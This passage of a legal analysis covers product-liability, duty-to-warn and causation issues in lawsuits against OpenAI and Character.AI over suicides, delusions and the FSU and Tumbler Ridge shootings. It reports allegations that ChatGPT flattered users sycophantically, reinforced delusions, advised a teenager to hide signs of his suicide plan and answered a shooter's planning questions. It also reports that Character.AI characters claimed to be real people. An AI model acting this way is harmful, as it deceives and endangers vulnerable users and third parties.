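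Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU), applies these elements to a chatbot in her suit. Joshi (2026) alleges in her *Complaint* that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could reinforce delusions and help people do harm, and that nothing about a "helpful, neutral, and safe tool" revealed these dangers. She says OpenAI gave no warning, and that a warning would have helped users, bystanders, the police or OpenAI itself intervene earlier.

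The last element is usually the hardest to prove. Some states, including Texas, presume that people would have followed a warning if the maker had given one. California's courts have generally not adopted that presumption, so the families in San Francisco will need evidence of what they would have done differently.

Plaintiffs like the failure-to-warn claim because it would require the company to warn people about its own product, but not to change users' posts or a chatbot's replies. A judge doesn't have to decide whether a flattering reply is protected speech, and jurors don't have to compare two versions of a model or estimate how many needless refusals the safer one would produce.

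The First Amendment still applies to failure-to-warn claims, because a court that penalises silence is in effect requiring speech. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has given governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A company could reply that the link between chatbots and emotional dependence is still disputed. Defeating a failure-to-warn claim also doesn't excuse a bad design. Under the 1998 Restatement, a maker that could reasonably have removed a danger can't just warn users about it.

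### What the warning would say, and to whom

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Whether this warning is adequate depends on the danger in question.

ChatGPT's general notice that its answers might be wrong comes closest to an adequate warning in cases of false medical advice. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment had that notice, although it didn't include a warning that a wrong answer could kill him.

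It is much weaker for delusions. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Someone who is delusional may be unable to check the facts, or may ask ChatGPT to check them. In another case, when a woman urged her ex-boyfriend to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity", according to Doe's *Complaint* (2026).

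The line does not cover dependence. A teenager could come to rely on ChatGPT for company even if all its answers were correct.

A product or its marketing can also undermine a warning. In a 1973 case about an antibiotic, the Supreme Court of California held that a drug company's heavy promotion could cancel out its printed warnings. Character.AI told users that everything its characters said was made up, but some of the characters allegedly insisted that they were real people. A plaintiff could argue that those claims cancelled out the disclaimer.

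Parents may be better able than children to act on a warning. Sewell Setzer's therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was causing his anxiety. A clear notice to his mother might have corrected that mistake, but a notice on the 14-year-old's own screen probably wouldn't have. A company can only warn parents it can identify, so such warnings depend on age checks and linked accounts.

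Adults usually have no parent supervising their use whom the company could warn. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to alert if OpenAI's automated systems and trained reviewers find that the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the feature as optional. Because users must choose to set it up, it protects only those who foresee that they might need it.

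### Evidence that OpenAI knew

Companies' own publications are good evidence that they knew of a danger, but only for injuries that came later.

| Date | What OpenAI published | Later deaths to which it is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o's safety report, which noted that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model | Adam Raine (April 2025) and all those below |
| March 2025 | A study with MIT linking heavier use to loneliness and dependence | Adam Raine, by three weeks |
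| April and May 2025 | Its explanations of the sycophantic GPT-4o update | The Greenwich deaths (August 2025) |
| August 2025 | An admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Mathias Habib (April 2026) |
| October 2025 | Estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis | Mathias Habib |

None of this proves that ChatGPT was dangerous in the way the families allege. The 2024 report discussed emotional reliance mainly in connection with ChatGPT's human-like voice. The MIT study, Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks, but lonely people may have used the chatbot more, rather than becoming lonely by using it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.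 The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, but it does make it hard for OpenAI to say afterwards that such conversations were too rare to mention.

The August 2025 admission is the most useful to plaintiffs because it is almost a warning. Mall (2026), in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent" but give an unsafe answer many messages later. A parent would learn far more from that than from a line about mistakes. But OpenAI published the admission four months after the FSU shooting, in which Elizabeth Mall was injured. The explanation of the GPT-4o update, which she also quotes, came nearly two weeks after the shooting. She will need earlier internal documents to prove what OpenAI knew at the time.

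### Warnings after an update

A maker's duty to warn doesn't necessarily end at the sale. The 1998 Restatement requires a later warning if a reasonable seller would give one, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it
- the seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning
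- the risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them

A company that sold a loader 20 years ago may not know who owns it now. OpenAI can show every user a message at their next login, so the second and third conditions are easy to meet. The duty also matters more for a chatbot, because the company can change the model without changing its name or appearance. For example, a user who had learned how far to trust GPT-4o in March 2025 had no obvious reason to trust it less in late April.

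OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that it had not announced the sycophantic update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. That promise shows that such warnings are practical. But such warnings don't help much with a defect the company has missed, and OpenAI wasn't testing for sycophancy when it approved the update.

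### Whether disclaimers and reminders work

Researchers have tested several kinds of notice, though rarely on people in a crisis. The largest effect was in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), which studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a financial company. Purchases fell by almost 80% when the caller disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. That setting differs from ChatGPT because those customers would otherwise have thought they were talking to a person, while people who open ChatGPT already know that it is software.

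Telling people that a text came from AI seems to have less effect when they are judging an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and a label naming AI as the author did not significantly change that effect.

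Warnings work better when they express doubt about a particular answer. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system used that phrase, people agreed with it less often and were more accurate overall, though they still accepted some wrong answers. More general expressions of doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This supports the plaintiffs' view that a permanent line about mistakes is not enough, but the better warning would be part of the model's reply, where the free speech defence is strongest.

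Warnings can also have drawbacks. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. A disclaimer and two other interventions reduced over-reliance, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after judging wrongly.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human might be painful for lonely users. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts by users of the companion app Replika and described people who became emotionally dependent on it even though they knew it was a machine. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026), in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that repeated reminders could deepen such users' isolation. This concern is plausible but not an experimental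 finding. No experiment has yet compared different notices over several months among people who already rely on a chatbot.

Overall, the research helps chatbot makers on the fourth element, causation. If a reminder wouldn't have changed a dependent user's behaviour, its absence didn't cause the injury. This argument is weaker against a parent who says a warning would have led her to delete the app.

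### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student, killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) and wounded several others. Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. Mall sued in July, and *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reported another survivor's suit in August.

Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT, in which he described loneliness, depression and bullying and discussed earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly answered questions about his weapons, told him when the student union was busiest and described how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. She says it gave him a suicide hotline only twice, despite his many questions about suicide, and never sent the chats to a human reviewer. Many of these questions could have come from a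 worried or curious student, so she stresses what they showed together.

Her failure-to-warn claim has a causation problem. Ikner would have seen any notice on ChatGPT's screen, but it probably wouldn't have stopped him. Chabba wouldn't have known to avoid the student union that day from a general announcement that chatbots can help violent people. A call to the police about Ikner might have saved Chabba, but the law treats warnings about a dangerous person differently from warnings about a dangerous product.

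In its September motion to dismiss Joshi's case, OpenAI also denied that it had any duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, Law360 reported. In motions against three of the FSU suits, it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about factual information is reasonable for a single question about when a building is busy, which a campus website might answer. It is weaker if the plaintiffs can show that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner or that the conversation as a whole revealed his plan.

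The lack of human review probably best supports Joshi's reply on free speech, because a company can alert a reviewer without changing anything ChatGPT writes.

### The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*

People normally have no duty to warn others about a third person's plans. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited therapists' liability to serious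 threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

The suits against OpenAI resemble *Tarasoff* to very different degrees.

| Case | Who allegedly knew of the danger | Intended victim | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | The psychologist | A woman he could identify | He told the police but not the victim |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | An automated system, a human reviewer and staff who received her report | The user's ex-girlfriend, allegedly named in his chats | OpenAI closed his account, then restored it |
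| Tumbler Ridge | An automated system and OpenAI staff | No named target in news reports | OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police |
| FSU | No person at OpenAI | People at a particular university | None |

In *Doe*, the closest case, the woman who won an order keeping her ex-boyfriend's account blocked alleges that OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025. A reviewer then decided that closing his account was a mistake. When she reported him in November, OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but did nothing. She hasn't seen his chat logs, so her description of them relies partly on emails and reports he sent her.

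The main evidence in the Tumbler Ridge cases is an alleged decision by OpenAI's management not to contact the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province, which has also sued, accuses company leaders of rejecting an internal recommendation to do so. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before she killed eight people.

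OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss these suits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In papers made public in December, the company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). It added that ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

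The comparison with therapists favours OpenAI in some ways, because a therapist has professional training, knows each patient and accepts responsibility for treatment. But the court in *Tarasoff* also relied on the therapist's ability to recognise danger, and OpenAI had a written record of the chats, a review team and the power to close accounts. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a duty to protect or warn would clarify an uncertain area of law.

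The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff*. It is an exception to the rule that bystanders have no duty to protect others, and the plaintiffs say that OpenAI was not a bystander because its product helped the attackers. If they are right, OpenAI might owe a duty under ordinary negligence law. This argument matters most in Florida, where an appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, although the legislature later required psychiatrists to report certain threats to the police. Judge Conway instead used Florida's rule about foreseeable risks to find that Character Technologies owed a duty to Sewell. Joshi similarly alleges that ChatGPT created a "zone of danger", but she is asking the court to extend the duty from a user to a user's victims.

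No court is known to have decided whether a chatbot maker must protect people its users threaten. Judge Seeborg's ruling in *Lyons* was about whether to wait for a state case, and the San Francisco order in *Doe* was temporary.

### The cost to privacy

A duty to report dangerous users would require companies to read more private conversations. OpenAI says its reviewers may already refer imminent threats against others to the police. In August 2025 it said it was not reporting self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

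The main difficulty is that attackers are very rare. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 100,000 of the others. (Only the number of users is a real figure.) The detector would flag about 8,000 innocent people, including novelists, gamers and people with intrusive thoughts. Even if human reviewers cleared 95% of those and missed no real attackers, OpenAI would report about 400 innocent people to the police each week, along with the 90 who were planning attacks.

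A duty to warn might also discourage people from confiding. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states that adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff* at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%, possibly because dangerous patients avoided treatment or hid their thoughts. Other differences between the states could have affected the result, and a chatbot isn't a therapist, but users can leave a chatbot even more easily. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge attacker complained about ChatGPT's newer model, said she would switch to other AI tools and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

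OpenAI cited the federal Stored Communications Act when it tried to keep her chats sealed. Where the Act applies, its emergency exception lets a company give messages to the authorities when someone's life is in danger, but not to a private person. OpenAI might therefore find it legally safer to call the police than to show Doe what her ex-boyfriend had written about her.

A narrower duty would apply only once a human reviewer had identified a serious and imminent threat, or a potential victim had reported one with evidence. It would expose far fewer innocent people, and it would probably cover *Doe* and possibly Tumbler Ridge, but not FSU. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, so a court would also have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

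## Whether the design caused the harm

A company that designs an app badly and warns nobody is still not liable to a person the app did not injure. Plaintiffs have to show both general causation, meaning that the product can cause that kind of harm at all, and specific causation, meaning that it did so in this person. For example, diesel exhaust might be able to cause lymphoma even if one railway worker's lymphoma had another cause.

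### The "substantial factor" test

In California a plaintiff must show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though its contribution can be small. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) requires only that the factor be more than "remote or trivial", and its notes quote a decision under which even "a very minor force" counts if it actually causes harm.

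A claim usually fails if the harm would have happened anyway. In *Soule*, General Motors argued that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles however it had designed the car, and the Supreme Court of California held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on that point. The question is whether the company's fault, such as a defect, caused the harm, not whether the product as a whole did. The Raines therefore have to prove that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT properly, not that he would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed. Most research makes a different comparison, between people who use an app and people who don't.

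The law makes an exception for causes that would each have been enough alone to produce the harm. If Instagram and TikTok would each have kept a girl awake until 3 am, neither company can avoid liability by blaming the other.

### Suicide and existing illness

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so a careless defendant was not liable for it. They made exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals and jails, and for those whose wrongdoing left the person unable to control the impulse. A California appeal court applied the second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), and made it easier for families to win if the defendant had meant to cause serious distress.

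Long (2019), in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule*, described a slight trend towards applying ordinary causation rules in suicide cases, although most courts were still reluctant to hold careless defendants liable. Nevada joined the trend in 2025 with *Bourne v. Valdes*, a medical malpractice case. Courts there now ask whether the suicide was a foreseeable result of the carelessness, according to the blog post *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025). South Carolina's highest court also rejected a special rule for suicide, in a widow's suit against Ford over an airbag. According to HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*, a judge there first decides whether the suicide was unforeseeable as a matter of law. If the judge doesn't find that it was, the jury decides whether it was foreseeable.

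A foreseeability rule would help the families suing OpenAI, because the company had written rules for conversations about suicide. The exception for uncontrollable impulses fits their cases less well. Adam discussed his plans for months, which OpenAI could call deliberation. His parents could answer that a depressed 16-year-old may be unable to control the impulse even if he can plan.

A user's existing illness doesn't defeat a claim. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a careless defendant remains responsible even if another person, an event or an existing condition also contributed substantially to the harm. A company owes damages only for the harm it added, but it owes them in full even if a healthier user would have been unharmed. Law360 reported that a Californian with bipolar disorder blames ChatGPT for deepening his delusions. He would have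 to separate that harm from the illness he already had.

Jurors may learn a lot about a plaintiff's private life. In April 2026 a Los Angeles judge allowed sensitive evidence about other possible causes of the alleged harm in a social media case, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

### Studies of social media

The best evidence on general causation comes from experiments in which researchers choose at random who stops using an app. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the others for one. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations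 (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users.

These effects are small. Suppose 100 in 1,000 people would be depressed without an app, and the app makes everyone's depression score worse by 0.06 standard deviations. About 111 in 1,000 would then be depressed, so the app would account for a tenth of the cases. When plaintiffs rely on population statistics alone, some courts have asked for evidence that the product at least doubles the risk, because only then would it probably have caused a typical user's illness. The Ninth Circuit reasoned this way in 1995 about a drug for morning sickness.

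But an average can hide large effects on a few people. Allcott and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram result. The participants were also adults, so the experiment can't show how these apps affect 12-year-olds.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges in the mid-2000s to measure its effect on students. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the evidence pointed to unfavourable comparisons with other students as a cause. The study supports the claim that social media can cause harm, but it is weaker support for the claim that the features now at issue caused it, because early Facebook had no autoplay or endless stream of short videos.

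The evidence on the companies' side includes *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2024), which combined 27 experiments and found an average effect that was not statistically different from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe social media is harming teenagers, objected that Ferguson had mixed experiments on very short breaks from social media with experiments on longer ones. A person who gives up an app for a day may feel worse because of withdrawal, so short experiments could hide a benefit of quitting.

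Long-term studies of children also conflict. Nagata and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, followed 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above the child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to later symptoms. Neither team controlled how much the children used social media, so something else, such as bullying, could have affected both their use and their mood.

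None of these studies isolates the effect of the endless feed or any other feature the plaintiffs blame. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) comes closer to testing a design. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, a tool for setting their own time limits reduced use of the targeted apps by 16% among those who received it.

Teenagers might not use optional time limits. In the Breathitt school district's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California cited testimony about projections that more than 99% of teenage Instagram users would ignore Meta's time-limit feature. The school district used this testimony to argue that Meta had knowingly offered an ineffective tool. But the testimony also creates a problem for the school district, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers has allowed claims only over limits that users choose to switch on. If hardly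 any teenagers would have switched on such a limit, its absence caused little harm.

Causation is simpler to argue for the claim about age checks, because an effective check would have kept younger children off the apps altogether. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of Breathitt's sixth graders, most of whom are 11 or 12, said they checked social media "every couple of minutes". Gonzalez Rogers held that jurors could infer that better age checks would have prevented some of this use. She did not require the district to separate the effect of each feature precisely, or to divide the blame among the companies, before trial.

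### Rulings on expert witnesses

Judge Kuhl's September 2025 ruling in Los Angeles County Superior Court shows how studies like these reach a jury. The court explained that a judge must exclude speculation but may not choose between competing scientific opinions. An expert on general causation also doesn't have to show that social media is the only possible cause of an illness, or discuss a particular plaintiff.

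One of the plaintiffs' experts, Gary Goldfield, reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. He applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations for judging whether a correlation is causal, such as whether the exposure came before the illness and whether more exposure goes with more harm. The companies objected that he had grouped different illnesses and different platforms together. They cited a case about acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy, in which a federal judge excluded experts for combining autism with other disorders. Kuhl replied that the social media plaintiffs allege a wide range of mental harm, and that the companies were really attacking Goldfield's conclusions.

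She did not let him testify about what the companies knew or should have known. She also barred the experts from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). She completely excluded only one expert, a Danish psychologist who, Bronstad reported, had done no research and offered no methodology.

Part of Kuhl's reasoning about content is weak. She noted that many of the studies found a link with poor mental health regardless of what the children were viewing, and thought this suggested that the platforms' design was responsible. But a study that didn't record what children watched can't rule out content as the cause. If most teenagers' feeds contain idealized bodies, for example, those images could produce the same correlation.

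Gonzalez Rogers has also admitted much of the plaintiffs' evidence. In February 2026 she refused to block six experts in the Breathitt case, Law360 reported. In March she excluded three opinions from two defence experts, and the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Lawyers at the defence firm Hollingsworth LLP criticized her approach in *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026). They argue that she left jurors to decide questions of reliability that belong to the judge, and that 2023 amendments to the federal evidence rules had reinforced the judge's role.

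Families suing chatbot makers have much less research to rely on, so the difference between state and federal courts could matter more to them. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a California appeal court allowed an expert to testify that diesel exhaust caused a man's lymphoma, although no study had established that link. It reasoned that the first victims of a new toxic product should not be denied a trial because research is unfinished. But a 2023 California decision upheld the exclusion of an expert who relied on a single trial of a diabetes drug and admitted that its result could have been due to chance. Judge Schulman has to follow both decisions in San Francisco, while Judge Seeborg would apply the federal rules in *Lyons*.

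### Studies of chatbots

In their petition to coordinate their cases, the ChatGPT plaintiffs allege that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". No experiment has shown this, and no ethics committee would approve an attempt to induce psychosis. Researchers have instead measured loneliness, dependence and judgement.

Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers didn't control how long anyone talked. After adjusting for time spent, average loneliness fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused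 this.

After the same adjustment, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who used text, which makes it harder for plaintiffs to blame human-like mannerisms. The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Its participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, whereas Adam Raine allegedly had more than 300 chats a day.

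Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to the comparison the law requires in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, users enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed growing signs of attachment and more interest in future AI companionship. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. This is good evidence that a trained trait can increase attachment, which is not itself an illness.

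Experiments on sycophancy have found effects after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 1,604 people advice about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. Because participants were randomly assigned, the replies probably caused these changes. The experiments don't show how long the changes last, or whether sycophancy could turn a suspicion into a delusion.

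*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could read the chats, in which the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also been losing sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. A case like hers can suggest how a chatbot might worsen an illness, but it can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot.

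A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The true number could be higher, because doctors don't always ask about chatbots, or lower, because becoming ill may lead people to talk to a chatbot more.

There is also evidence that chatbots can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used it for four weeks, more than in those on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations, which makes Therabot quite different from an unsupervised general chatbot. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking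 about suicide, but the survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group.

Such benefits count in a company's favour when jurors weigh them against a design's risks. They don't establish whether a chatbot injured a particular user (specific causation), since it could help one user and injure another.

### A base-rate example

The number of tragedies involving ChatGPT users is weak evidence of general causation, because ChatGPT has so many users. According to the plaintiffs' petition, filed with the Superior Court of California, it had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. More than 40,000 Americans die by suicide each year, as Long noted, or about 12 in every 100,000 people.

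If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, and its users had the same suicide rate as other Americans, the expected number of deaths among its weekly US users would be:

67,700,000 × 12 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 8,100 a year

That is about 22 deaths a day. Some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand, and some would have told it how they felt. Lawyers could therefore find dozens of distressing cases even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused.

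The same arithmetic shows why stable national statistics can't clear OpenAI. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, it would cause about 81 extra deaths a year. Chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 90, so the extra deaths would be almost impossible to detect. A 1% reduction would be just as hard to detect. The example is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and other factors that affect risk.

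It would be better to compare similar users who received different versions of the model. OpenAI let a small number of users try the sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it in April 2025. If it chose them at random and kept the data, the families' experts could compare how often messages about delusions or self-harm appeared in their chats and in those of users who still had the old version. This would isolate the effect of the design change, though the test would probably be too small to measure an effect on deaths.

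### Chat logs as evidence

Population studies can't settle what happened to one person, but a chat log can help. It contains the user's own words and the model's replies, in order, whereas a record of scrolling may show which videos a girl watched and for how long, but not what she thought of them. The law journal post *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) calls the messages in the *Raine*, Shamblin and Greenwich cases "striking".

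Sometimes a chat log supports a narrower causal claim than the scientific studies address. For example, ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam Raine not to leave a sign of his plans. If his parents can show that this advice removed a real chance of rescue, they don't have to show that ChatGPT made him suicidal, so OpenAI's evidence that he had suicidal thoughts years earlier doesn't answer this claim. They would still need to persuade jurors that he would otherwise have left the sign, and that somebody would probably have seen it and saved him.

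Jurors might be able to draw such an inference without a medical expert. California generally lets them decide causation without one unless the issue is too complex for common experience. The social media companies' lawyer argued in October 2025 that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Bloomberg Law reported that Kuhl wondered when an expert should be required, and asked if that should depend on whether a distressed person had gone to a medical professional. Jurors need less medical knowledge to judge a claim about a missed rescue than a claim that flattery caused psychosis.

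Logs can also mislead, especially when lawyers quote only parts of them. The Raines quote messages in which ChatGPT appears to isolate their son, while OpenAI says a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Either side could build a convincing story from a few dozen messages out of thousands. It would be fairer to have independent readers classify the entire log using rules both sides had agreed on in advance.

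Even a complete chat log leaves out most of a person's life. A boy might tell ChatGPT about his loneliness but not about a fight at school that day. He might also be inventing a character or testing what the chatbot will say. Sycophancy also makes the cause harder to identify. If he writes that only ChatGPT understands him and it agrees, he may repeat the idea more strongly. The log then shows his belief growing, but it may not show whether the chatbot's replies strengthened the belief or only reflected it. The visible text may also omit saved memories and the system prompt, which affected the replies.

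Experts could give a safer version of the model the same conversation up to a critical message, and repeat the test many times to see how often it replies better than the original did. That would be strong evidence about the design. But a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next, and there is no record of how the conversation would have continued.

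## From June 2026: state suits and new statutes

Proving that a chatbot injured a particular person is the hardest part of many families' cases. Every US state has a consumer protection law against misleading or unfair business practices, and a state attorney general can often win under it without proving such an injury, as New Mexico's did against Meta.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law on deceptive practices on 1 June 2026. The state's *Complaint* defines a deceptive practice as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Florida therefore has to prove what OpenAI told the public and why it was misleading. It doesn't have to find a parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of the statement and whose child was then harmed.

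The usual defences are also weaker. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's statements about its own product, and the First Amendment lets states punish misleading advertising. OpenAI's best reply is that some of its statements are too vague to mislead anyone. Florida objects to OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", but a judge might consider that an ordinary corporate boast. The claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to test, because jurors can compare it with the settings a 14-year-old got.

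Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. The maximum would be $200 million if a court found one violation for each of 20,000 children, but only $10,000 if it counted one misleading statement seen by all their parents as a single violation.

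Claims that a practice was unfair are harder to prove than claims that it was deceptive. Florida has to argue that the injury to consumers was substantial, that they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. This test is close to the risk-utility test for a design defect, and it requires much of the evidence about causation that a deception claim avoids.

### Kentucky and Florida

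Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026, within days of the news that Megan Garcia had settled. The state could still sue because it wasn't a party to her settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer, privacy and online child safety laws. No court is known to have ruled on whether Kentucky's allegations are true.

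Florida's suit against OpenAI is broader than an ordinary consumer case. Four of its ten counts rely on the consumer protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Because Florida asserts that ChatGPT is a product, a state judge there may have to decide whether it is one, a question the California courts haven't yet answered.

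The product claims are probably the weakest part of the case. One of Florida's proposed alternative designs is that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and tested more, but that is a complaint about care rather than a different design. Florida also counts human extinction, a danger Altman has discussed, among the risks that outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. A design claim has to concern the product people were using, and a fear about future AI has little bearing on a chatbot released in 2024. It's also unclear whose injury the state is suing over. Florida asks for damages on behalf of its "general public", whereas tort law normally compensates a claimant for its own loss.

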